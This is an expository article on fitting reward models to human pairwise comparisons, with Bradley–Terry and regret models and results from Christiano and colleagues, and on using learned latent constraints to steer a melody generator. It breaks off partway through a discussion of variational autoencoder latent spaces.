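# Reward models learned from human comparisons, and their use to learn constraints on generative models

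## Steering a trained generator by a rule no one can write down

A generative model is a program that learns from many examples, such as photographs, melodies or texts, and produces new ones. Its users often recognise what they want when they see or hear it but cannot describe it precisely enough for a machine to check. One remedy is to show a person pairs of outputs, ask which in each pair is better, and use the answers to fit a reward model, a function that scores any output. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to train simulated robots and programs that play video games. In *Latent Constraints* (2017), Engel, Hoffman and Roberts showed how to impose a condition on a generator after training, and suggested at the end of the paper that the two methods might be combined.

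Suppose a musician has a program that writes melodies, most of them competent but of no use to her. She can usually tell after a few bars whether she would use a melody in her own songs, but she cannot say what the ones she would use have in common. Christiano and colleagues had this kind of goal in mind when they asked for a method that works where people can recognise the right behaviour but cannot demonstrate it.

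### What the generator does

Engel and colleagues trained a melody generator that can stand in for hers. They collected over 1.5 million publicly available music files and cut them into more than 3 million different 16-bar melodies. The program stores a melody as 256 steps, one per sixteenth note, and each step holds one of 130 values: a new note at one of 128 pitches, a continuation of the previous note, or a rest. That allows roughly 10<sup>541</sup> different sequences. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so a useful generator has to produce sequences from the tiny fraction that resemble music.

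The generator works with latent vectors, lists of 512 numbers that each stand for a whole melody. An encoder turns a melody into a latent vector, and a decoder turns the vector back into a melody. Training adjusts both until the decoder's output is close to the encoder's input. This alone gives an autoencoder, which compresses melodies well but is poor at generating new ones. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, nothing organises the space of latent vectors, so one picked at random usually decodes to nonsense.

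A variational autoencoder adds the missing organisation. Its encoder produces a small cloud of vectors for each melody, described by a mean and a spread, and training pulls these clouds towards one standard bell-shaped distribution. The quantity that training maximises is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where x is a melody, z a latent vector, q(z|x) the encoder's cloud for that melody and p(z) the standard distribution. The first term is high when the decoder recovers the melody from its code. The second is a penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another) that grows as the cloud departs from the standard shape. To get a new melody, the program draws 512 numbers from the standard distribution and decodes them. The two terms pull against each other, and a generator tuned for faithful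 copies tends to produce strange new samples.

The latent space is also well suited to steering. *A Hierarchical Latent Vector Model for Learning Long-Term Structure in Music* (Roberts, Engel and colleagues, 2018) presented a closely related generator, MusicVAE, and showed that the average of two melodies' vectors decodes to a melody with features of both. According to *AI Song Contest* (Huang, Koops and colleagues, 2020), the band Yacht used MusicVAE to look for melodies lying between songs in its back catalogue.

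A diffusion model starts from training examples to which a fixed procedure adds a little random noise at a time until nothing of the original remains. A neural network learns to reverse these steps, and the model generates new output by running the reversal from pure noise. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) attributes today's best generators of images, audio and video to this method. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, produces a sequence from left to right, choosing each piece based on the pieces before it. It matters for control that a language model ordinarily has no single vector that fixes the whole output in advance, and that a diffusion model reaches its output through many steps.

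A musician in 2026 is more likely to use one of these types than a plain variational autoencoder. *MusGU+* (Ibáñez-Martínez, Serra and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten current music systems, all of which produce sound rather than notes. Three use diffusion on compressed codes, two are built like language models and only one is a variational autoencoder. The review lists no architecture for the commercial services Suno and Udio. The newer models have not solved her problem. The review cites studies in which musicians struggled to get what they intended from text prompts, especially in timing, arrangement and expressive detail.

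### Rewards, constraints and comparisons

A reward function takes an output and returns a number, which is higher for better outputs. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Someone has to supply the function, and this can be hard. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward must be computable from the robot's sensors, and a robot trained on a simple formula will often score well but leave its owner dissatisfied.

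A constraint is a condition that an output either meets or fails. Under a reward, a good rhythm can make up for a dull ending, but if the musician requires that a melody fit her singing range, a good rhythm can't make up for a note she cannot reach. "Melodies I would use" is also a constraint, though her reasons for accepting or refusing a melody may well involve trade-offs.

She could tell the system about her taste by scoring melodies from one to ten, but scores drift. A melody she gives a seven at the start of the session may get a five once she has heard forty more. If she compares melodies instead, she doesn't have to decide what a seven means. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

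Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured the difference on a crowdsourcing site. They ran seven tasks with 100 people each, and randomly assigned each person either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. They then turned the numbers into comparisons so that they could test both groups the same way.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
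|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

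Comparing did better in every row on both measures. But the last row is the most relevant to the musician because it comes closest to a question of taste, and there the advantage in error was only two percentage points. Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so "error" in those two rows means disagreement among the people asked. That figure mixes carelessness with honest differences of opinion, so it is a poor measure of how consistent one person's answers would be.

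A comparison also carries less information than a score, since it yields one bit while a score out of 100 can take a hundred values. Shah and colleagues worked out when comparisons are still the better choice. If people give n scores spread evenly over d items, and each score carries noise of standard deviation σ<sub>c</sub>, the best guaranteed squared error per item is dσ<sub>c</sub>²/n. With comparisons the error depends on n and d in the same way, multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise in a comparison and on how far apart the items are in quality, so more data does not favour either method. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) also concludes that the better method depends on the noise levels and the range of qualities. The theory gives no usable cut-off, since the upper and lower bounds in the 2014 paper differ by a factor of at least 400,000. The practical advice is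 to measure the noise first on a few items whose true values are known. The musician has no such items, but she could repeat some questions and count how often she contradicts herself.

Even simpler questions may be useful. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) point out that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can be cheaper and easier to give than comparisons, and that a few of them quickly show roughly which items are good. Comparisons are better for ordering items of similar quality, but much of the effort is wasted if the system keeps asking about two bad ones. Goldberger and Rudi also note that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different people. This matters less when a single musician gives all the answers.

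Time limits her more than it did most of the people in these experiments. Christiano and colleagues' contractors watched clips of one or two seconds and took 3 to 5 seconds to answer the average question. A 16-bar melody in four-four time at 120 beats per minute lasts 32 seconds. If she listens to both melodies in full, she can make about 56 comparisons an hour.

### What the older methods cost

The musician could avoid all this if existing methods gave her enough control. The most direct method is to retrain the generator with labels, so that it learns what each attribute sounds like and can produce it on request. Engel and colleagues object that such conditional models need labels for the whole training set, and that every new set of conditions means expensive retraining. The labeling alone rules this out for the musician, because listening once to 3 million melodies of 32 seconds would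 take about three years without a break.

A lighter version is to continue training on a small, well-chosen collection. Several of the 13 teams that Huang and colleagues surveyed after a songwriting contest in 2020 did this, and one adapted a language model to lyrics ranging from uplifting pop to German death metal. This shifts the general style, but it requires examples that already have the desired property. So does a related method, which averages the latent vectors of such examples and adds the result to a new vector.

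Filtering, which means generating many melodies and keeping the good ones, needs no training, but it takes many more draws as conditions are added. If a random melody meets independent conditions with probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub>, …, it meets all of them with probability p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × …, and the expected number of draws per success is one divided by that product. Engel and colleagues report that 0.43% of random melodies from their generator, or about one in 230, stayed entirely within the scale of C major, and 0.04%, or one in 2,500, had at least 192 notes. If the two rules were independent, about one melody in 580,000 would meet both. The true rate is probably lower, since a melody with more notes has more chances to leave the scale.

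A computer can check those two rules without help. If the musician would use one in twenty of the melodies that pass, the program must draw around 11.6 million melodies, on average, for each one she keeps, and she must listen to twenty, which takes her nearly eleven minutes. If she would use a smaller share, or if there were no rules to filter the melodies first, listening would take up nearly all the time.

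People do work this way. In one contest, several teams described generating and curating material as painstaking, though another found the amount of it exhilarating. One team generated over 450 melodies and basslines. That team also trained a classifier of "catchiness" on rankings of songs and used it to filter melodies before an artist heard them. This learned judgement of quality left the artist fewer melodies to listen to, but the generator kept producing unwanted ones at the same rate.

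The remaining option is to write the rule down. Engel and colleagues did so for the two conditions above, with functions whose value runs from 0 to 1:

$$c_{\text{pitch}} = \frac{\text{notes in the permitted set}}{\text{all notes}}, \qquad c_{\text{density}} = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{number of notes}}{192}\right).$$

Both functions are exact, take little compute, and correctly measure the properties they were written to measure. But a melody that plays middle C 192 times and then goes silent gets full marks on both. Adding a rule against repetition, and then another against whatever gets past that one, would amount to writing a theory of her own taste, which she cannot do.

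### The proposal of 2017

Engel and colleagues steered a trained generator to meet conditions that a program can check, without changing the generator. They trained a second, small model to predict from a latent vector how well the decoded melody would score, and a third to move vectors towards higher predicted scores. The scoring function does not have to be a formula, and the proposal relies on this.

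It takes up the last two sentences of their discussion of future work. In the first, they thought active or semi-supervised learning could reduce the number of examples needed to learn a constraint. In active learning the system chooses which examples to ask about; semi-supervised learning combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. In the second, they write that "Real-time constraint learning would also enable new applications" and that it "might be fruitful" to extend their reward approximation to "incorporate user preferences", citing Christiano and colleagues. For the musician, a reward model fitted to her comparisons would replace c<sub>pitch</sub> and c<sub>density</sub>, and the system would learn her constraint while she worked.

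This was a suggestion, without an algorithm or an experiment. In the rule-based experiments it was meant to extend, formulas rather than people scored every melody. The hand-written functions have a maximum value of 1, which means that the melody satisfies the rule. A score fitted to comparisons has no value with that meaning, and the suggestion doesn't address this difference.

Later work came close to learning constraints from live human comparisons. *Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary, Engel and colleagues, 2018) applied latent constraints to a program that draws sketches, and trained on the facial expressions of 28 people looking at 334 drawings. In a later blind test, people preferred the steered sketches 2,843 times and the originals 1,770 times. The facial expressions were human judgements but not comparisons, and the researchers collected them before training rather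 than during it.

*Generative Melody Composition with Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization* (Zhou, Koyama and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that plays a user several two-bar melodies from MusicVAE and uses the user's choice of the best one to decide where in the latent space to look next. To make the search manageable, Zhou and colleagues reduced the space from 512 dimensions to 4, which lost some variety. In simulation, the system came reasonably close to a target melody after about 20 rounds. The human evidence is thin, since only two novices tried it. Both were pleased, though one complained that some suggestions did not fit the next passage of the piece. The system learns from live preferences, but it searches for one good melody and does not give the musician a constraint to apply to later ones.

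To get from the 2017 suggestion to a tool she could use, someone has to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. How do answers of the form "this one rather than that one" become a function that can score melodies she has never heard?
2. How does a condition on melodies become a region of the latent space, and how does a program move a vector into it without wrecking the music?
3. Does the method survive when the scores come from people instead of a formula?
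4. Can a learned reward steer diffusion and language models too, and what happens when their outputs exploit its mistakes?
5. If comparisons only say which melody is better, where does "I would use this" begin?
6. Which pairs should the system play her, when an hour allows about 56 of them?
7. Can all of this run fast enough that she is still at the keyboard when it finishes?

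## How human comparisons become a reward function

Christiano and colleagues developed their method for programs that act over time, such as the controller of a simulated robot. At each step, the controller receives an observation and chooses an action. Ordinarily, the task also supplies a reward at each step. In the 2017 experiments, a neural network called the reward model estimated that reward instead, and it learned only from answers to questions about short clips.

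### From clips to a record of answers

Three processes run at the same time, without waiting for one another. In the first, the controller acts, the reward model scores each step, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the controller to collect more predicted reward. The second cuts clips of one to two seconds from this behaviour and shows them to a person in pairs. The third refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far. The reward therefore keeps changing while the controller is learning to maximise it, so Christiano and colleagues used policy-gradient algorithms, which had already worked with changing rewards.

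The person can answer left, right, tie or "can't tell". The system discards "can't tell" answers and stores each of the others as a triple (σ<sup>1</sup>, σ<sup>2</sup>, μ), where σ<sup>1</sup> and σ<sup>2</sup> are the clips and μ divides one unit of preference between them. A clear choice gives the whole unit to the winner, and a tie gives half to each. The musician would need both "tie" and "can't tell". Two melodies she likes equally should end up with similar scores, but if she can't compare a lullaby with a march, recording a tie would pull their scores together for no reason.

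The record doesn't include how much better the winner was. Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, allowed labels to take any value between 0 and 1 and report higher rewards on simulated robots than with the fixed labels. However, a program produced the graded labels, using a formula that based the strength of a preference on how good the winner was, regardless of the gap between the clips. Two excellent clips that nearly tied would therefore count as a strong preference. The result is weak evidence that people can usefully grade their own preferences.

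Researchers were already working on learning from comparisons before Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper. Christiano and colleagues say that the way they ask for preferences closely follows a 2012 paper by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, and that their basic approach of learning a reward and then optimising it is that of Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag in 2012 and 2014. Wilson's group assumed that the reward measured distance from an unknown target behaviour, and tested their method on answers generated by their own statistical model. Akrour's group built the reward from hand-coded features, worked on small problems and showed people whole runs.

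The 2017 paper's contribution was scale. Its robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, while Akrour's problems had four. Neural networks replaced the hand-coded features, and contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm made many of the comparisons. Because people judged short clips, Christiano and colleagues could collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times the human time.

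### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

The answers are choices and the reward model produces numbers, so the method needs a rule that connects them. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. To apply it to clips, they add up the predicted rewards within each clip and set the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to

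$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp\sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp\sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^2, a_t^2)},$$

where r̂(o, a) is the predicted reward for taking action a after observation o. If R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub> are the two sums, this simplifies to 1/(1 + e<sup>−(R<sub>1</sub>−R<sub>2</sub>)</sup>), the logistic function of the gap between them. Chess ratings work in the same way: the difference between two players' Elo points gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

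Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2.0 in the first clip and 1.0 in the second. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 0.731 that the person prefers the first. Raters sometimes pick the wrong clip even when the right answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random. The probability becomes 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708.

The reward model is fitted by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly its probabilities predict the recorded answers:

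$$\text{loss}(\hat{r}) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)} \Big( \mu(1)\log \hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2)\log \hat{P}[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big).$$

Each answer adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A confident correct prediction adds almost nothing, while a confident wrong one adds a lot. The allowance for slips puts a ceiling on the second case:

| Gap between the sums | Chance of preferring the higher clip | The same, with 10% random answers | Loss if the person picks the lower clip | The same, with 10% random answers |
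|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.708 | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.907 | 3.05 | 2.38 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.950 | 10.0 | 3.0 |

The allowance limits how much any single answer can add to the loss to about 3. Without it, one careless answer about an obvious pair could outweigh dozens of careful ones.

An answer about a whole clip does not show which moment decided it. The network can learn this from many clips because it scores every step with the same weights. If a robot's falls appear mostly in losing clips, the best way to reduce the loss is to give low reward to falling wherever it occurs. The network also computes its score from what happens in a clip, so it can score clips that nobody has compared. In the original Bradley–Terry model, each item has its own number, and a new item has none until someone compares it. The musician needs the network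 because she won't have heard nearly all of the melodies she wants scored.

The simplest reward model for whole outputs scores each one with a weighted sum of its features. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) shows that fitting this model amounts to logistic regression on the differences between two outputs' features. Suppose a model of the musician's taste adds 0.2 for each note per bar and subtracts 0.1 for each semitone in the largest leap. Melody A has eight notes per bar and a largest leap of 12 semitones, so it scores 0.4. Melody B has six notes per bar and a largest leap of 5 semitones, so it scores 0.7. The model predicts that she will choose A 43% of the time. If she keeps choosing A, fitting will increase the weight on notes, shrink the penalty for leaps, or both. Only comparisons between other melodies can show which of these changes is right.

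A reward model for text takes its features from a trained language model, which represents a prompt and its answer as a list of numbers (4,096 in LLaMA 7B). Developers replace the language model's last layer with one that outputs a single score, then usually train the whole network on the human comparisons.

Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons identify only the differences between scores. Adding five to every score changes no prediction, so the scores have no natural zero to mark where an output becomes good enough. The size of a difference is estimated from how consistently the person chooses. If the musician hears the same pair four times and picks A three times, the best-fitting gap under the plain formula is 1.1. If she picks A every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap fits best.

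### Three networks and some answers held back

A network can also fit a few hundred answers almost perfectly and still score new clips badly. To guard against this, Christiano and colleagues penalised large weights. They held out a fraction 1/e of the answers, about 37%, and adjusted the strength of the penalty to keep the loss on these answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers. A ratio well above that range means the network is memorising answers, while a ratio close to 1 means it could safely fit the training answers more closely.

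They also trained an ensemble, of three networks in most experiments. The system drew a separate sample for each network from the record of comparisons, with replacement, so some comparisons appeared more than once and others not at all. It normalised each network's rewards before averaging them, because each network's scores have an arbitrary zero and a network with a wider range of scores would otherwise dominate the average. The system also used differences between the networks to choose which clips to show people next.

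With 700 answers, about 257 can be used for checking. After an hour of listening to whole melodies, the musician would have only about 21 for checking, and a few unusual answers among them could push the ratio out of its range. The rule for setting the penalty would need to change to be useful to her in a first session.

### What the 2017 experiments found

Most of the experiments used tasks that already had a reward function. The controller never received it, but the researchers could use it to measure how well the controller had learned. They also removed other clues to the reward, such as the score on the game screens, which they blacked out. They stopped ending episodes when a robot fell over, because the controller could have learned from the ending that falling was bad.

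Each task had three versions. In one, people compared the clips. In another, a program compared them, always choosing the clip with the higher true reward. In the third, the controller learned from the true reward in the usual way.

| | Simulated robots | Atari video games |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 8 | 7 |
| Human comparisons per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Length of each clip | 1.5 s | 1.7 s |
| Runs averaged per curve, synthetic answers or true reward | 5 | 3 |
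| Runs per curve, human answers | 1 | 1 |

On the robots, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match learning from the true reward, though progress was less steady. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient on every task except Ant, in which a robot has to walk. On Ant, human answers did significantly better. The instructions asked raters to favour clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a good way to teach walking. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

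With 1,400 synthetic answers, the controllers did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it was positive for any behaviour that usually led to reward later.

The games were harder. With 3,300 synthetic answers, the method matched or came close to ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert it came close but learned more slowly, and on SpaceInvaders and Breakout it improved substantially but didn't catch up. Human answers usually worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of synthetic ones, and were often comparable to 40% fewer synthetic answers. On Qbert, the controller trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, training on human answers worked better than training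 on the game's own reward. A controller that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns any reward from the game, but raters gave it credit for getting closer.

Every human curve comes from a single run, so on any one task we cannot separate the effect of human answers from luck. Conditions also varied: one of the researchers answered the questions for two of the robots, and on a third a contractor did not keep to the schedule. The evidence that a reward learned from people can train these controllers comes from many tasks, so it is much stronger than the evidence for ranking people against the synthetic program on any one task.

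The researchers then taught behaviours that had no reward function, making the comparisons themselves. In less than an hour, they used 900 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright each time. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to keep level with the traffic after about 1,300, although changes in the background confused it. The evidence for all three behaviours is video, because there was no true reward to measure them against.

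The backflip is the closest of these results to the musician's problem, but it took 900 comparisons. At 56 comparisons of whole melodies an hour, that many would take her 16 hours, and the 5,500 used for each Atari game would take her 98 hours.

### Shorter clips, and scores instead of comparisons

She could save time by comparing four-bar excerpts. Two take 16 seconds to hear, so she could make up to 225 comparisons an hour. Christiano and colleagues tested something similar on the robots by replacing the clips with single frames. Performance got worse, and they concluded that matching the original results would take significantly more comparisons. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame.

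Clip length also affected how long raters took to judge. With very short clips, they spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers aimed for the shortest clip in that range. A musician's tool could find its own best length in the same way, by timing her answers to excerpts of two, four and eight bars. The 2017 figure of one to two seconds need not apply to music, where a phrase may take several seconds to make sense.

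In a second test, the network learned from scores instead of comparisons, predicting the exact total reward that a program supplied for each clip. On the robots this worked much less well than comparisons, even though the scores contained no human error. The researchers thought this was because rewards varied greatly in scale, which made the exact numbers hard to predict. On the Atari games, where they had already reduced rewards to little more than their sign, the two methods gave different results, but neither was consistently better.

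Comparisons may therefore be easier for a network to learn from, in addition to the gains in speed and accuracy that Shah and colleagues measured in people. This advantage for the network may be smaller in the musician's case, because scores from one to ten already have a limited range.

### Do people add up rewards?

The formula scores a clip by adding up the reward at each moment, but someone watching may also consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash but has not yet hit anything, so it has lost no reward. In the other, it escapes a likely crash with a scrape, so it loses some reward. The first clip has the higher total reward, but Knox and colleagues expect most readers to prefer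 the second.

They propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible. Let V*(s) be the highest total reward still obtainable from situation s. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip that starts in s<sub>0</sub> and ends in s<sub>k</sub> is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_k)\Big).$$

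The clip with less regret is more likely to win:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1)\big).$$

Suppose a robot is six steps from its goal and loses one point per step. If a clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, it loses 2 points in the clip and needs to lose only 4 more to reach the goal. That total of 6 is the smallest possible loss, so the clip's regret is 0. If another clip shows it taking two steps away, it loses 2 points in the clip and at least 8 more afterwards. That total of 10 is 4 more than necessary, so the clip's regret is 4. The summed rewards within the two clips are equal, so the Bradley–Terry model applied to them predicts an even split, while the regret model predicts that 98% of answers will favour the clip in which the robot moves towards the goal.

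When outcomes are partly random, Knox and colleagues compare the expected result of each action with that of the best action available, so buying a lottery ticket does not count as a good decision just because the ticket wins. The full formula sums V*(s<sub>t</sub>) − Q*(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) over the clip, where Q* is the expected total reward after taking action a<sub>t</sub> in state s<sub>t</sub> and acting as well as possible from then on, and V* is the value of Q* for the best action in that state.

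One argument for the regret model is that, if people choose by regret, it can recover a reward function with the same best behaviours as the true one, given unlimited comparisons. The summed-reward model cannot guarantee this even when people choose by adding up rewards. If every step in the example above gained one point instead of losing one, all clips of the same length would gain the same amount, so no comparison between them would change. But a robot trained on the new reward would avoid the goal forever to keep collecting points.

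Knox and colleagues also collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people, after removing participants who had misunderstood the task. Participants were recruited online and learned a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid to make a delivery, gaining 50 points on arrival and losing 50 for hitting a sheep. They learned the points before comparing any clips, so the researchers knew the true reward. On answers held back from fitting, the average loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, against 0.69 for guessing. This means the summed-reward model gave a typical answer about a 54% chance and the regret model about 57%. Regret describes these people better, but neither model captured most of what determined their answers.

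The choice of model mattered more when there were few answers to learn from. When Knox and colleagues split the data into sets of roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often, although the difference was not statistically significant at the smallest size. With larger sets, both models always reached that level. If anything, the comparison favored the summed-reward model, because the data included a second batch of pairs collected specifically to help it. Without that batch, it produced driving that was worse than random. Learning with the regret model is slower because it requires estimating the best possible future for every candidate reward function. The experiments did not include deep learning.

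### Why the simpler assumption worked anyway

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) argues that if people judge by regret, the network in the 2017 method learns the optimal advantage instead of reward. The optimal advantage is how much worse each action is than the best one available. A controller that treats it as reward still ends up with the same best behaviour, which would explain why the method works. The controller also learns faster, because it finds out at once whether an action was good. This agrees with what Christiano and colleagues saw with 1,400 answers, but regret cannot explain their result because their synthetic program judged by summed reward.

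The learned advantage is an estimate, and its errors can bias a controller toward or against finishing a task. Knox and colleagues found that using the estimate as a reward, rather than using it correctly, changed performance in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. They still consider this misuse serious for systems whose safety depends on learned rewards.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object to the regret model for a different reason, which is that it works only if the rater's beliefs about the task are correct. Suppose a rater wrongly thinks that a robot can leave the left side of a grid and reappear on the right, next to treasure. She will favour clips in which it moves left. A system built on the assumption that she knows the grid will learn that she wants the robot on the left. Marklund and Van Roy instead add the rewards in the clip to the future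 reward the rater expects, even if she is wrong, and learn the two parts separately. They prove that under certain assumptions this recovers her actual goal.

Their evidence comes from theory and simulation, with no human raters. Even on a grid of 25 squares, their system needed about 15,000 comparisons to recover the reward to within an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both clips ended in the same place, because the expected futures then cancelled out. *SP3O* (2026) proposes another compromise, which partly accounts for the future but requires the rater to know less about the task than the regret model does.

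A different response is to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 124 people, who watched clips from the delivery game. Some saw each clip's summed reward, some saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. Those who saw a number gave answers that fitted the corresponding model significantly better, although nobody had told them to use it. Training people to judge by one rule also worked in the same game, with ten people per group. In a new game, only those trained on summed reward kept to their rule. The researchers suspect that judging by regret there was too tiring. Changing only the question had weaker effects, significant in only some cases.

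The contractors in the 2017 experiments were told, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", and for the games they were also told to ignore how the player had got into its situation. These instructions ask people to judge by something close to summed reward. The participants in the delivery game had no such instruction, so the two experiments do not contradict each other. People can apparently judge in either way, and the instructions influence which they choose.

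### Judging a whole output

Regret and summed reward give the same answer when two clips start from the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Knox and colleagues mention this as a special case, but it is the usual one for a generator. Nothing can follow the end, so V* is zero there, and the two starting values cancel:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1) = (V^*(s_0) - R_2) - (V^*(s_0) - R_1) = R_1 - R_2.$$

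Complete melodies meet these conditions. Each starts from nothing, and the musician doesn't have to imagine what would come after it ends. The system can therefore give each melody one score and put the two scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. Adding points to each step is no longer a problem either, because the generator always writes 16 bars and can't collect more points by continuing.

The difficulty returns if she compares excerpts to save time, because she may prefer a plain opening to a striking one when she can hear how it could develop. It also returns if she judges each melody as part of a longer song, as one of the novices did with Zhou and colleagues' system.

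The same holds for language models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most training compares single answers, for which the competing models of preference make largely the same predictions. Their predictions can differ in a longer conversation, where an answer's value may lie mainly in what it leads to.

Other problems arise whether or not the output is complete. Bradley–Terry allows only a certain kind of inconsistency. If the musician chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the formula implies that she chooses A over C 88% of the time. Real preferences need not follow this pattern. She might choose A over B for its rhythm, B over C for its ending, and C over A because it is easier to sing. If she always answers this way, the model's best fit gives all three melodies the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, however many of her answers it is trained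 on.

A comparison also leaves out the reason for the choice. Liu and colleagues give the example of someone who asks two chatbots who the president of South Africa is. One names Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that this was true at its last update, and suggests checking a recent source. The person prefers the second answer, but we can't tell from the record whether the name or the caution was the reason. The musician's choices will be just as hard to interpret when two melodies differ in rhythm, range and ending.

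People also disagree with each other. Christiano and colleagues suggest that inconsistency between contractors is one reason human answers did worse than synthetic ones on some games. Pooling answers can also produce scores that match nobody's preferences. If half of a group always chooses A and the other half always chooses B, the fitted scores are equal, although no one in the group is indifferent. A tool trained only on the musician's answers avoids this, but her answers may still change from one day to another.

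The setting in which she answers could also change the scores. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they thought the answers would train a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it what they thought it ought to learn. The musician will know that she is training her system, so if it keeps producing dull rhythms, she may reward a lively one in a melody she would never use. The wording of the question matters too. "Which is better?" may lead her to judge the music in general, while "Which would you rather use in a song?" is much closer to what she wants the system to learn.

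## How a constraint is learned in a generator's latent space

A reward model scores every melody, but if the musician used it only as a filter, the generator would still produce mostly unwanted ones. Engel and colleagues leave the generator unchanged and train a small network, the critic, to predict from a latent vector whether the decoded output will meet a condition. A program can then search for vectors that the critic rates highly and decode only those. Engel and colleagues call the critic a latent constraint because it identifies the region of the latent space that holds acceptable outputs.

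Much of the method was developed on photographs of faces, which posed a second problem. The generator could reproduce a photograph sharply, but random vectors often decoded to bizarre images. A critic for "smiling" is of little use if most vectors don't decode to a realistic face.

### Why random vectors decode badly

During training, the decoder only receives vectors from the clouds that the encoder makes around real examples. When the generator produces something new, the vector comes from the standard distribution p(z) instead. This would cause no trouble if the clouds together filled the standard distribution evenly. Averaging them over all N training examples gives the distribution of encoded data,

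$$q(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} q(z|x_n),$$

and in practice q(z) leaves holes, which are regions where p(z) is high and q(z) is very low. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) explains that the decoder almost never meets these regions in training, so vectors from them typically decode to something unlike the data.

The training objective penalises each cloud for departing from the standard distribution, so it may seem odd that holes survive. Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*, explained this by splitting the average penalty into two parts:

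$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x_n)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = I(n;z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first part, the mutual information, measures how much a latent vector reveals about which example it came from. It can't exceed log N, the information needed to pick out one example among N. The decoder depends on this information to make a faithful copy, so training keeps it high. The second part measures the mismatch between the encoded data and the standard distribution. It could fall to zero without making the copies any worse, but Hoffman and Johnson found that it did not. They trained autoencoders on 60,000 handwritten digits, for which log N is 11.0 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural):

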